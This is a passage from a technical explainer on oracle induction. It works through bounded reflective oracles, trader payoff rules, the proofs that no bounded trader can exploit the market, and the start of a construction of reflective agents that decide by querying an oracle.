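The solutions are 1 and 1/15, and by a standard result about branching processes, the smaller one is the probability that the computation ends. It would therefore run forever with probability 14/15. Two samples are also far too few to estimate a probability to within a tiny fraction of a percent, and taking more would make the process even less likely to end. Calculating the exact distribution would never succeed, because we would need the result before we could start.

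A trader that tried to compute today's price this way would enter the same regress. OI(t) might select that trader, which would start another run of OI(t), and so on. The time limit would stop the trader after f(t) steps, leaving it with the trivial constraint.

Each run queries the oracle instead of starting other runs. The program submits a formula, a threshold and a description of OI(t), which it can write because a program can obtain its own source code, and the oracle returns one bit. The trader does the same. After enough queries, OI(t) outputs a world and halts.

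We still need to show that the oracle can answer all these queries consistently. According to the existence theorem for bounded reflective oracles, it can if every machine involved respects the resource bound and queries the oracle only about other such machines. *Oracle Induction Proofs* checks this by estimating the running time of each subroutine:

- Choosing one bit takes on the order of l(t) queries, each with a threshold of about l(t) digits. This takes about l(t)² steps per bit, and l(t)³ for the whole world.
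- The trader's formula can be up to f(t) symbols long, and the program copies it for every bit, which adds f(t)l(t) steps.
- Simulating f(t) steps of an arbitrary program takes about f(t) log f(t) steps.
- OverBudget makes up to t additions of fractions whose digits grow with every multiplication, for a total of about t³l(t)² steps.

These are the terms of the bound given earlier. Every loop has a fixed maximum length, and TradeToBool cuts off any trader that takes too long or attempts a forbidden query. So all the machines stay within the bound whatever the oracle answers, which is the strict condition the existence proof needs. They can make only the four kinds of query in the table, so the set of queries is closed as well as finite, and the theorem applies.

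Once we fix the oracle's answer probabilities, OI(t) is an ordinary randomised program with finitely many possible runs, and adding up their probabilities gives the forecast. The forecast in turn makes the oracle's answers correct. The same reasoning applies to the traders, whose behaviour depends only on their coin flips and the oracle's answers about prices.

### One day with two worlds and one trader

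The smallest example has a single proposition, so the only worlds are 0 and 1. (The real algorithm covers more than t bits on day t, so it needs at least two on day 1.) Suppose it is day 1 and every random program behaves like the same trader. Let q be the price of the proposition, which is the probability that OI(1) outputs 1. We ignore binary search errors.

If the trader always outputs the constraint "the bit is 1", OI(1) outputs 1 with probability 1/2 when it takes the coin-flip branch and with probability 1 otherwise. The price is 1/32 + 15/16 = 31/32, or about 97 cents. This example does not refer to today's forecast, because the constraint fixes the only bit.

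Now suppose the trader flips a coin, outputs "the bit is 1" on heads and the trivial constraint on tails. On tails, NextBit looks up today's price, and OI(1) outputs 1 with probability q. So

q = 1/32 + (15/16)(1/2 + q/2).

The solution is q = 16/17, or about 94 cents. The price is almost as high as before, even though the trader bets only half the time, because the part of the forecast that copies the market also copies the effect of the bet. If the trader always output the trivial constraint, the equation would be q = 1/32 + (15/16)q, which gives q = 1/2. A market in which nobody bets therefore assigns all worlds equal probability, even though it mostly copies itself.

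The most interesting trader looks at the price first. It queries the oracle about whether today's price is above 0.7. If the answer is 0, it considers the proposition cheap and outputs "the bit is 1". If the answer is 1, it considers it expensive and outputs "the bit is 0". Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then

q = 1/32 + (15/16)(1 − a).

As with the liar machine, q is consistent only at the threshold of 0.7, so the price is exactly 70 cents. If q were higher, the trader would always bet on 0, and q would be 1/32. If q were lower, the trader would always bet on 1, and q would be 31/32. Solving for a gives 43/150, so the oracle answers 1 about 29% of the time.

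When a run of OI(1) gets past the coin-flip branch, the program draws the trader and runs it. The trader writes a query about OI(1) with threshold 0.7 and receives 0 or 1. The trader then outputs the corresponding constraint, TradeToBool confirms that the constraint is satisfiable, and NextBit outputs the only possible value of the bit. The program never runs a second copy of OI(1).

Logical induction does not allow this trader, because it jumps from buying to selling at 70 cents. The oracle inductor can allow it because the oracle answers randomly at equality. In a logical inductor, a continuous version of the trader would stop trading at about 70 cents. In the oracle inductor, the trader keeps betting, on 1 about 71% of the time and on 0 about 29%, which is close to the market's forecast of 70% and 30%. The small difference comes from the coin-flip share.

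A trader that follows the market instead of opposing it can leave the price undetermined. Suppose it queries the oracle about whether the price is above 0.5, then bets on 1 if the answer is 1 and on 0 if it is 0. Like the machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers about it, this trader has three consistent solutions, with prices of 31/32, 1/32 and 1/2. The program OI(1) is the same in all three cases, so the forecast also depends on which oracle we choose. Later days have to use the same oracle answers for day 1, because budget checks look up old prices and a different answer could turn a trader's past gains into losses.

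## How a trader's bet is scored, and how it compares with logical induction

Diffractor scores a trader's constraint with a betting rule that looks quite different from share trading, but most bets of one kind can be translated into the other.

### The payoff rule

Each day the trader pays one dollar and spreads it over the possible worlds. Let T(x) be the amount it places on world x. These amounts add up to 1, so T is a probability distribution, like the market's forecast P for that day. If x is the true world, the trader receives

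T(x)/P(x)

dollars. For example, a trader that places 30 cents on a world with a forecast probability of 10% receives $3 if that world is the true one. The coin-flip share of the forecast keeps P(x) above zero, so the ratio always exists.

If P is right, the bet is fair, because the average payment is the sum of P(x) · T(x)/P(x) over all worlds, which is the sum of T(x), or one dollar. Statisticians use the same rule to test hypotheses. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) credits Shafer with the principle that anyone who claims an outcome follows a distribution P should be willing to sell any payoff at its average value under P.

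T is the market's forecast P conditioned on the trader's constraint B, so T(x) is P(x)/P(B) in worlds that satisfy B and 0 in all others. If the trader picks its constraint at random, T is the average of the conditioned forecasts, weighted by the probability of picking each constraint. The trivial constraint gives T = P, so it pays back exactly one dollar in every world. The market can therefore safely substitute it for the output of a trader that runs too long or exceeds its budget.

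After t days, the trader's value in world x is

−t + T₁(x)/P₁(x) + … + Tₜ(x)/Pₜ(x),

where each day's forecast uses only as many bits of x as it covers. *Oracle Induction Proofs* uses this formula throughout. Payments are never negative, so a trader can lose at most one dollar a day, but it can win much more. A dollar on a world with probability 1/1,000 pays $1,000. The definition of exploiting the market stays the same, with this value in place of the value of the trader's shares.

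Because the forecast is a mixture of the traders' distributions, the rule works like pooled betting at a racetrack. It divides the pool in proportion to what each trader contributed to the probability of the true world. Suppose there are two worlds and two traders with equal weight, each paying in $1, and ignore the coin-flip share and estimation errors. One trader bets (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.4, 0.6), so the forecast is (0.6, 0.4). The traders receive $1.33 and $0.67 in the first world, and $0.50 and $1.50 in the second. Both pairs of payments add up to the $2 paid in.

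### Translating bets into shares

Suppose the forecast gives B a probability of 0.25 and the trader outputs B. Then T(x) is 4P(x) wherever B is true and 0 elsewhere. The trader receives $4 if B is true and nothing if it is false, so it gains $3 or loses $1. In a logical inductor, a trader that spends $1 on four shares of B at 25 cents each has the same possible gain and loss. In general, betting P conditioned on B is the same as spending $1 on shares of B, because both pay 1/P(B) dollars if B is true and nothing if it is false.

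A trader that wants only one share outputs B with probability 0.25 and the trivial constraint otherwise. It receives 0.25 × $4 + 0.75 × $1 = $1.75 if B is true and $0.75 if B is false. It therefore gains 75 cents or loses 25 cents, as it would by buying a single share.

A trader cannot place a negative amount on a world, so it sells a share of B by buying a share of "not B" instead. Selling B at 25 cents gains the trader 25 cents if B is false and loses it 75 cents if B is true. Buying "not B" at 75 cents has the same result, so the trader outputs "not B" with probability 0.75 and the trivial constraint otherwise. This works because the prices of B and "not B" always add up to one dollar in an oracle inductor.

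With both translations, a trader can buy low and sell high. For example, it could buy a share of B at 40 cents on day 3, sell one at 60 cents on day 9, and output the trivial constraint on all other days.

| | Day 3 payment | Day 9 payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is true | $1.60 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| B is false | $0.60 | $1.60 | $0.20 |

The trader makes 20 cents whether or not B is true, and nobody has to find out which.

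### Translating shares into bets

To translate a whole day's orders, the trader outputs B with probability s · P(B) for each purchase of s shares of B, and "not B" with probability s · (1 − P(B)) for each sale of s shares. It outputs the trivial constraint with any remaining probability. The translation fails if the probabilities for the orders add up to more than 1. Their sum is also the amount in dollars the trader would lose if every share it bought became worthless and it had to pay out on every share it sold. Diffractor therefore requires that this loss not exceed one dollar a day.

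For example, eight shares of B at 25 cents each cost $2. The trader has paid in only one dollar, so to match this purchase it would have to receive −$1 when B is false, and T(x) would have to be negative. The restriction limits losses but not gains, since at a price of one cent the trader can buy 100 shares with its dollar.

The extreme case may be logically impossible. For example, a trader that buys three shares of B and three of "not B" at 50 cents each has an extreme loss of $3, but it breaks even in every world. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) gives a more general translation, which multiplies the payment in each world by that world's probability under P. In this example every payment is one dollar, so T is P. The method gives a valid T whenever the day's orders lose at most one dollar in every possible world. However, the trader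 must also be able to produce T within its time limit by randomly choosing constraints. Diffractor's condition makes this easy.

A trader whose daily risk never exceeds some fixed amount, such as $50, can meet the one-dollar limit by dividing all its orders by that amount. Its losses are still bounded and its gains still have no upper limit, so it still exploits the market. The one-dollar limit therefore excludes only traders whose daily risk grows without bound.

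An oracle inductor's trader must also evaluate its own strategy in polynomial time, whereas a logical inductor's trader only has to write down a formula, which the market evaluates. A short formula can square a price of 0.3 100 times in a row, but the exact result has more than 10³⁰ digits. The oracle inductor's trader looks up prices with binary search and does the arithmetic itself. Its estimates have small errors, so its payoffs only approximate the share trader's, though more queries bring them closer.

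### Why the payoff does not reward honest reporting

Because T is a probability distribution, it is tempting to read it as the trader's belief about the world. But a trader can usually do better by betting something else. Suppose there are two worlds, the market's forecast is (0.5, 0.5), and the trader believes the probabilities are (0.6, 0.4). If it bets its belief, it receives 0.6/0.5 = $1.20 in the first world and 0.4/0.5 = $0.80 in the second. By its own belief, it expects

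0.6 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = $1.04.

If the trader places the whole dollar on the first world, it receives $2 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.20. Its average profit is therefore 20 cents, compared with 4 cents for the honest bet.

The expected return on a dollar bet on world x is the trader's probability for x divided by the market's, so the best bet places everything on the world with the highest ratio. A trader that gives the first world probability 0.51 makes the same bet as one that gives it 0.99, so the bet shows only which way the trader would move the price.

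The best bet may be on a world the trader thinks is unlikely. If the forecast is (0.9, 0.1) and the trader believes (0.8, 0.2), it should bet its dollar on the second world, where it has a 20% chance of receiving $10. Anyone who read this bet as a belief would conclude that the trader is certain of the second world, although it considers the first four times as likely.

If the trader reinvested all its money each day, its returns would multiply. The usual aim in that case, which goes back to John Kelly, is to maximise the average logarithm of the return, and the best bet is then the honest one, with T equal to the trader's belief. In the first example, the honest bet would make money grow by about 2% a day, while the all-in bet would eventually lose everything. But the oracle inductor takes one dollar a day, however much the trader has won, and adds up the returns.

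A trader with a limited budget has reason for some caution. Suppose its belief is correct and it makes the same bet on a new proposition every day. The probability that it is ever down $3 is (2/3)³, or about 30%, with all-in bets, and (2/3)¹⁵, or about 0.2%, with honest bets, which gain or lose 20 cents each. However, the risk is lower because the stakes are smaller. A trader could reduce its risk just as well by outputting an all-in constraint 20% of the time and the trivial constraint otherwise, which would give the same payoffs as the honest bet.

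In Solomonoff induction, which also gives short programs more weight, we can treat each program's predictions as a hypothesis about the world, but in the oracle inductor, T may be only a profitable bet against today's price. Diffractor calls the lack of an incentive for accurate reports "slightly worrying" and concludes that we cannot truly attribute beliefs to individual traders. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* makes a similar point about statisticians, who may bet against a hypothesis without believing in any particular alternative.

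This problem affects the individual traders more than the forecast. Traders are arbitrary programs, and most have no beliefs to report. An honest trader also never expects to lose, because betting its own belief returns at least one dollar on average, whatever the forecast is. So a fast program that kept making better predictions than the market could profit by betting them honestly, even though a bolder bet might earn more.

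### Which properties carry over

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most properties of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. If that trader's strategy can be translated into bets, and no trader can exploit the oracle inductor, then the oracle inductor has the property too. Diffractor states that almost all the traders in the paper can be translated, but does not go through them individually. The following examples are typical.

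| Property | Trader that exploits a market without it | Money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The price of each proposition converges | buys a share when the price is low and sells it when the price is high, over and over | at most $1 a day |
| Theorems that a fast program can list get prices near $1, often long before their proofs appear | buys a share of an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof and repeats | at most $1 at a time |
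| If exactly one of k propositions is true, their prices add up to about $1 | buys one share of each if the total is too low, and sells one of each if it is too high | at most $k a day, so it divides its orders by k |
| The price of a proposition that nobody can refute does not converge to 0 | spends 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on | at most $1 in total |

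In the full proofs, these traders respond continuously to prices, as a logical inductor requires, but an oracle inductor can also handle the abrupt versions described here.

To cover all the paper's traders, the time limit f(t) must grow faster than every polynomial, as 2ᵗ does. If f(t) = t², a trader that needs t³ steps runs out of time.

Two theorems need more work, because the traders in their proofs may risk more and more money. Diffractor's Conjecture 1 is that both can be proved using traders whose extreme losses are at most one dollar a day. If it is true, the oracle inductor inherits all the properties in the paper. *Oracle Induction Proofs* does not settle the conjecture, and no later proof or refutation appears to have been published.

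### Learning from feedback

The first of the two theorems is Affine Unbiasedness from Feedback. If the market prices a sequence of propositions, and a program can work out whether each one is true before the next is priced, then the average difference between price and truth approaches zero. "Affine" means that the theorem also applies to combinations of shares, such as two of A minus one of B.

Suppose instead that prices are repeatedly too low on average, but with long periods in between when they are too high. A trader that buys one share each time profits overall in the first case but may lose a huge amount in this one. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader avoids this by starting with one dollar and always betting a fixed fraction ε of its current wealth. Its losses can never exceed the first dollar, but its bets grow with its wealth. If ε is 0.1 and it has $1,000, it buys up to 100 shares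 at once. Dividing its bets by a constant, however large, therefore can't keep them all within a dollar a day.

A cap on the bets appears to solve the problem. Let the trader bet the fraction ε of its wealth or one unit, whichever is smaller. To see that it still exploits the market, we measure its wealth W on a modified scale:

- G(W) = W, if W is at least 1/ε;
- G(W) = (1 + ln(εW))/ε, if W is less than 1/ε.

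If a bet makes a profit of y per unit, with y between −1 and 1, then G rises by at least y − εy², provided ε is small. The paper uses the same inequality for the uncapped trader, with the logarithm at every level of wealth. G has therefore risen by at least εn whenever the average profit over the first n bets is above 2ε. If the prices are biased infinitely often, we can choose ε so that this happens for arbitrarily large n. The trader's wealth then has no upper limit, while its losses cannot exceed its first dollar. On any day it only sells its last position and buys a new one, so dividing its orders by a constant keeps the largest possible loss below one dollar. This would prove the first half of Conjecture 1.

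### Conditional forecasts

By the other theorem, Closure Under Conditioning, replacing every price in a logical inductor with the price conditional on ψ gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. To prove it, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that some trader exploits the conditional market, then build another trader that copies it in the original market.

The copy uses contracts that pay out only if ψ is true. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. The copy buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, which costs nothing overall. If ψ is false, all these shares are worthless and the copy breaks even. If ψ is true, it gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 40 cents.

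The original trader could be any program, so its bets may grow without limit. Conjecture 1 is therefore limited to originals that risk at most one dollar a day. Even then, the copy's extreme loss can be much larger. If the price of φ conditional on ψ is 99 cents, the original can sell 100 conditional shares and risk only one dollar. The copy sells 100 shares of "φ and ψ" and buys 99 of ψ, so its extreme loss is $100. That loss would require "φ and ψ" to be true and ψ to be false, which is impossible, but Diffractor's condition still counts it.

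In an oracle inductor, we can avoid this by copying the bet directly. With probability P(ψ), the copy outputs the original's constraint with "and ψ" added. Otherwise, it outputs "not ψ". In the example with a conditional price of 40 cents, suppose the original outputs φ. The copy outputs "φ and ψ" half the time and "not ψ" half the time. It receives 0.5/0.2 = $2.50 if both φ and ψ are true, nothing if ψ is true but φ is false, and 0.5/0.5 = $1 if ψ is false. The copy therefore gets the original's payoffs when ψ is true and breaks even when ψ is false, and it never risks more than its daily dollar.

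This falls short of a full proof because the copy also has to reproduce how the original responds to conditional prices, which it can only estimate, by dividing one binary-search result by another. If the original changes its bet abruptly at a conditional price of 40 cents, a tiny error in the estimate can make the copy choose the opposite bet.

### Traders that exist in only one of the markets

Conjecture 2 is that some polynomial-time logical-induction trader exploits an oracle inductor that no polynomial-time oracle-induction trader can exploit, and that the same holds with the two kinds swapped. It also appears to be open. Diffractor considers it less important than Conjecture 1 because it does not affect which of the listed properties the oracle inductor has.

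Each kind of trader can do things that the other cannot. A logical inductor's traders can make bets that grow without limit and write formulas that they have no time to evaluate. An oracle inductor's traders can randomise. For example, a trader that flips 100 coins and outputs the result as its constraint places an equal amount on each of 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. To make the same bet in a logical inductor, it would need to write a separate order for almost every world. It is not known whether either kind of trader can turn these abilities into unlimited profit. Growing bets are not always essential, since the capped trader exploits the same biased prices with bets of limited size.

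## Why no bounded trader can exploit the oracle inductor

*Bounded Oracle Induction* states that no trader can exploit the oracle inductor if its program takes fewer than f(t) steps on day t. *Oracle Induction Proofs* proves this by contradiction, in three theorems modelled on the proof for logical inductors. Suppose some trader exploits the market. By Theorem 1, it still does so under a large enough budget. By Theorem 2, the supertrader, which mixes all the budgeted traders, then exploits the market too. But by Theorem 3, the supertrader can never gain more than one dollar in total.

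A trader only has to meet the time limit from some day onwards. If f(t) = 2ᵗ, a trader that takes 10t³ steps is too slow until day 15 and fast enough from day 16, so the market ignores its first 15 bets. Each of those bets could have gained or lost only a limited amount, so a trader that exploits the market with them also exploits it without them. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we replace its prices on finitely many days with arbitrary ones, including 0 for every proposition. We can't replace the oracle inductor's forecasts as freely, because it pays a trader T(x)/P(x) dollars, and a forecast probability of 0 for a world x on even one day would make the payoff infinite or undefined.

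### A floor under every probability

Very small probabilities are also a problem. If P(x) is one in a million, an error of one in a million in its estimate could halve the estimated payoff or make it infinite. The market must therefore estimate P(x) with an error that is small relative to P(x), which is possible only if P(x) cannot be arbitrarily small.

The coin-flip share of the forecast, δ(t) = 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾, guarantees this. Each of the 2ˡ worlds gets an equal part of it, where l stands for l(t), so every world has a probability of at least

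δ(t) · 2⁻ˡ = 2⁻⁽ˡ⁺ᵗ⁺³⁾.

Each binary search takes

d(t) = l + ⌈log₂ l⌉ + 2t + 7

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up, and ends with an interval of width ε = 2⁻ᵈ⁽ᵗ⁾. By Lemma 2 of the proof, every world has a probability of at least nε, where n = l · 2ᵗ⁺⁴. (The lemma's statement has "above" where it should have "below", as its proof makes clear.)

For example, if the forecast has two bits on day 1, the coin-flip share is 1/16 and the floor is 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64. The search takes 2 + 1 + 2 + 7 = 12 rounds, so ε = 1/4,096. Since n = 2 × 32 = 64, nε is also 1/64.

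In the formula for d(t), the first l + t + 3 rounds narrow the interval to the size of the floor. Another t + 4 rounds make the relative error small and halve it every day. The remaining ⌈log₂ l⌉ rounds are needed because the market samples a world one bit at a time, and the errors of all l bits multiply.

### From one bit to a whole world

Lemma 1 makes this precise. Suppose Approx is sampling a world under a constraint B. Let b be the probability that OI(t) outputs a world that satisfies B and begins with the bits chosen so far, and let a be the probability that the world also has a particular next bit. The correct probability for that bit is a/b.

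NextBit estimates each of the two probabilities it needs to within ε/2. For a next bit of 0, it subtracts the estimated ratio for 1 from 1, which combines the two errors, so the proof allows an error of ε in each of a and b. The bit's actual probability then lies between (a − ε)/(b + ε) and (a + ε)/(b − ε). Both a and b include at least one whole world, so each is at least nε. The bit's probability is therefore a/b times a factor between (n − 1)/(n + 1) and (n + 1)/(n − 1). If the constraint allows only one value for the bit, there is no error.

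Multiplying over all l bits gives the lemma. If P*(x | B) is the probability that Approx outputs x, then

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ˡ · P(x | B) ≤ P*(x | B) ≤ ((n + 1)/(n − 1))ˡ · P(x | B).

The factor on the right is about 1 + 2l/n, which is 1 + 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾. The relative error is therefore about as large as the coin-flip share, however many bits the forecast has. The following values are for l(t) = t + 1, the shortest forecast that the definition allows:

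| Day | Coin-flip share | Floor | Rounds per search | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 12 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1/32 | 1/256 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1/256 | 1/16,384 | 26 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 1/8,192 | 1/16,777,216 | 42 | 0.012% |

The actual errors are usually much smaller. In the earlier two-bit example, the world 11 had conditional probability 4/9, or 0.44444. With 12 rounds per search, Approx outputs 11 with probability 0.44446.

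### Why traders need budgets

The supertrader contains every program, including many that lose money every day. Suppose a 20-bit program exploits the market and gains 50 cents a day. Its weight is about one in a million, so it earns the supertrader about 0.00005 cents a day. A three-bit program that loses a dollar a day has weight 1/8 and costs the supertrader 12.5 cents a day. Without budgets, the supertrader would keep losing money even though one of its members exploits the market, and Theorem 2 would fail.

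A budget limits the losing program's losses. But no single budget suits every trader, because a trader whose winnings eventually grow without limit may first be down $1,000 in some world that the deductive process has not ruled out. The mixture therefore includes every program with every whole-dollar budget b, weighted by 2⁻ᵇ. The weighted losses then have a finite total, because the sum of b · 2⁻ᵇ over all b is 2. Weights proportional to 1/b² also have a finite sum, but they would not work because the weighted losses would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

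### A budget that never interferes

Theorem 1 shows that every exploiting trader has a budget under which it can make all its bets. If the trader's value never falls below −b dollars in any world that is still possible, a budget of exactly b may be too small, because the check requires a dollar in reserve and uses estimates rounded against the trader.

To assess a trader in world x, OverBudget divides a low estimate of each day's bet Tᵢ(x) by a high estimate of the forecast Pᵢ(x) and adds up the results. Lemma 3 gives limits for this total after t days. With y = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ˡ, it is at least

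Σ max(y · Tᵢ(x) − ε, 0) / (Pᵢ(x) + ε)

and at most

(1/y) · Σ Tᵢ(x)/Pᵢ(x).

The true total is at least t − b, since the trader has paid in t dollars and is never down more than b. The proof finds three ways in which the assessed total can fall short of this:

- On some days, the trader may have placed less than tε on x, and OverBudget may count the bet as zero. Since Pᵢ(x) is at least nε, each of these bets really paid less than t/n. Together they paid less than t²/n, which is below 5/64 of a dollar.
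- On all other days, subtracting ε removes at most a fraction 1/t of the bet. This costs at most $1 over t days.
- The remaining relative errors cost less than 1/4 of a dollar.

The trader's assessed value therefore stays above −b − 85/64, or about −b − 1.33. With a budget of b + 3, the market ignores the trader only if this value is below −(b + 3) + 1 = −b − 2, which never happens. With a budget of b + 2, the limit would be −b − 1, and the assessed value could fall below it.

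One inequality in the proof fails for t = 1 because it multiplies by a number that is negative in that case. The conclusion still holds, since no trader can lose more than a dollar on the first day.

### How much a budgeted trader can lose

Theorem 2 also requires a limit on a trader's losses. By Lemma 4, a trader with budget b never loses more than b + 1/4 dollars. Sampling errors can overstate a trader's value, but by less than 25 cents, so a trader with an assessed value of at least −b + 1 has a true value of at least −b + 3/4. It may then lose one more dollar, which could lower its value to −b − 1/4. The lemma assumes that the market ignores the trader from then on.

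This last assumption does not hold for the algorithm defined in *Bounded Oracle Induction*. A trader that narrowly fails the check can pass it later, because OverBudget measures past days with the current day's d(t) rounds. OverBudget also scores the bets the program would have made without a budget, including those the market ignored.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has a true value of −$3.999999, but the check estimates it at just below the limit of −$4. While the market ignores the trader, its program outputs bets that would have won $50. When a more accurate estimate puts the trader back above the limit, the check counts the $50 as if the trader had received it. The trader can then lose about $50 more before it fails the check again, which takes its true value to about −$54. The proof does not limit how large these uncollected winnings can be or how often this can happen.

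The gap closes if OverBudget measures a trader's total through day n with d(n) rounds, whatever the current day is. The estimates for day n then stay the same, so a trader that fails the check once keeps failing it. Lemmas 3 and 4 already assume this precision, and the argument for Theorem 1 still works. Alternatively, OverBudget could score only the bets that the market accepted.

### From one trader to the supertrader

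With Lemma 4 in place, Theorem 2 takes only a few lines. The supertrader's value is the weighted sum of its members' values. Each program has some total weight P(A), and these weights add up to 1. Even if every member lost as much as its budget permits, the supertrader would lose only

Σ 2⁻ᵇ · (b + 1/4) = 2 + 1/4 = 9/4 dollars.

If one member's winnings grow without limit, so does its weighted contribution to the supertrader's winnings, while the other members' losses can reduce the total by at most $2.25. The supertrader therefore has unbounded gains with bounded losses, so it exploits the market.

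This argument requires the weights to stay the same from day to day. On day t the market draws only f(t) bits of program text and a budget of up to about f(t) dollars, but this is equivalent to drawing from the full list of programs and budgets. A program that runs for f(t) steps can read at most f(t) bits of its own text, so all longer programs that begin with the same bits behave identically that day. A trader that loses at most a dollar a day cannot have used up a budget of f(t) dollars by day t, because f(t) is greater than t.

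### Why the supertrader cannot win

Let S(x) be the amount that the supertrader places on world x on day t. If OI(t) could sample perfectly under a constraint, its forecast would be

P(x) = δ · 2⁻ˡ + (1 − δ) · S(x),

where δ stands for δ(t). The supertrader would then receive S(x)/P(x), which is at most 1/(1 − δ) dollars for each dollar it pays in. Since Approx samples with a small error, Lemma 1 adds a factor:

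S(x)/P(x) < ((n + 1)/(n − 1))ˡ / (1 − δ) < 1 + 2⁻ᵗ.

The supertrader therefore gains less than 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t in any world, and less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total. This proves Theorem 3. With the short forecasts in the table above, the middle expression limits the gain to 13.5 cents on day 1, 6.5 cents on day 2 and about 0.02 cents on day 10.

The supertrader is only a way to keep accounts for all the traders together. The market never runs it as a trader, so it doesn't have to obey the time limit f(t). Theorem 3 holds whichever world is true and whatever the traders do, since it relies only on how OI(t) builds its forecast.

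Together, the theorems give an explicit limit on what a trader can win. For example, a trader whose program is specified by 20 bits and who is never down more than $2 has a budget of $5 under Theorem 1. Its weight is therefore 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻⁵, or about one in 34 million. The supertrader's value is at least the trader's winnings times this weight, minus $2.25, and it is always below $1. The trader's winnings therefore stay below 3.25 × 2²⁵ dollars, or about $109 million. This limit doubles with each extra bit of program text and each extra dollar of budget, so the theorems rule out unlimited profits but allow very large ones.

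### How strong the oracle has to be

All these estimates rely on correct answers from the oracle, so its time bound must cover every machine that the market or a trader asks about. *Oracle Induction Proofs* adds up the cost of each subroutine:

| Subroutine | Order of running time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| BinSearch | l² | writes about l thresholds of about l digits each |
| NextBit | f + l² | copies the trader's constraint and runs two binary searches |
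| Approx | fl + l³ | calls NextBit l times |
| TradeToBool | f log f + l | simulates f steps of the trader |
| OI | l³ + fl + f log f | calls TradeToBool and Approx |
| OverBudget | t³l² + f | adds up to t fractions |

Here f stands for f(t). Up to a constant factor, the last two rows add up to the bound given earlier:

O(l(t)³ + t³l(t)² + l(t)f(t) + f(t) log f(t)).

The t³l² term comes from assuming that OverBudget keeps exact fractions and multiplies them by long multiplication, which takes about t²l² steps for each of up to t days.

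The largest term depends on the day. Suppose l(t) = t² and f(t) = 2ᵗ. Ignoring constant factors, the t³l² term is 10 million on day 10, compared with 1 million for l³ and about 100,000 for fl, so the budget check determines the bound. By day 30, fl is nearly a trillion, over 40 times t³l².

This count assumes that every query in a binary search describes its machine in fewer than d(t) bits, but the description includes the trader's constraint, which can be up to f(t) symbols long. If the program has to write out the whole query in each round, Approx needs on the order of fl² steps for these copies instead of fl. The program could avoid the extra steps if the description stayed on the query tape and only the threshold changed. The proof works either way, because it needs only some finite bound that covers all the machines, but if the tape doesn't keep the description, the oracle has to be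 stronger than the formula suggests.

If even one kind of machine exceeded the bound, the oracle could give false answers about it. For example, if OverBudget ran too long and the oracle always answered 0, the market would never stop a losing trader, and the supertrader's losses could grow without limit. If the oracle always answered 1 instead, the market would ignore every trader from day 2 on. The forecast would then give every world the same probability apart from small errors, and "1 + 1 = 2" would stay at about 50 cents long after it was proved. False answers about OI(t) itself would do even more damage, because the lemmas assume that binary search measures its probabilities correctly.

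### One oracle for all days

The required strength grows without limit, so an oracle with a fixed time bound C can serve only finitely many days. For example, if f(t) = 2ᵗ, the term f(t) log₂ f(t) alone exceeds one million on day 16. A bound of a million steps would cover at most 15 days, before counting the other terms and the constant factors.

We could choose a new, stronger oracle each day, but the oracles would have to agree about the past. Suppose the day-1 forecast gives a proposition a probability of 31/32, and a trader bets its dollar that the proposition is false. If it is false, the trader receives $32. But suppose the day-2 oracle uses a different solution, in which the day-1 forecast for the proposition was 1/32. The budget check would then credit the trader with only $1.03. The market could exclude traders that had done well and keep others that had lost far more than their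 budgets, so neither Theorem 1 nor Lemma 4 would hold.

The solution is to keep all the old answers when the bound rises, which closed sets of queries make possible. Later days add new queries about old forecasts. For example, a search on day 1 may take 12 rounds to measure a forecast, while the budget check on day 10 may take 42 rounds to measure the same one. The later queries have longer thresholds, but they cannot change the day-1 forecast because OI(1) never uses them. They only measure more precisely a probability that the old answers already determine.

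The numbered queries of *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* let us describe the result as a single oracle. We can give OI(i) the number i, and each day's program then queries the oracle only about forecasts with its own number or a smaller one, as the rule requires. An unbounded reflective oracle would also work for every day, and the three theorems would hold without any analysis of running times. But we could no longer compute the forecasts day by day.

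## Agents that choose by querying the oracle

Unlike the oracle inductor, an agent acts in the world it forecasts, so its model of the world also has to be right about its own decision. A coherent reflective agent is one whose model includes its own decision procedure and correctly predicts what that procedure does. Fallenstein and colleagues construct such an agent in their 2015 paper. It makes a single query to the oracle and takes the answer as its action.

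### The world program and the comparison machine

The construction starts with a world program W, a probabilistic oracle machine that simulates the agent's environment and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is uncertain about the laws of physics or the starting conditions, W picks one of the agent's hypotheses at random, with the probability the agent assigns to it, and simulates it. W contains the agent's program, A, which outputs 0 or 1.

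The agent follows causal decision theory, so it judges an action by what the action would cause. This requires a counterfactual version of the world, W_A(a), which replaces A's output with the action a and leaves everything else unchanged. If the agent is a robot in a simulated world, for example, W_A(1) overrides the signal from its decision-making component with a 1. W_A must match the original world program W when it is given the action the agent really takes, so W = W_A(A).

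A lookup table u gives each outcome a rational utility between 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1. The agent should take the action with the higher expected utility. It cannot estimate U₀ and U₁ by running W_A many times, because the world may contain other agents that do the same, and the simulations would never end.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a comparison machine E. It runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each, looks up the two utilities u₁ and u₀, and outputs 1 with probability

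(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise. The agent's program is then

A = O(E, 1/2).

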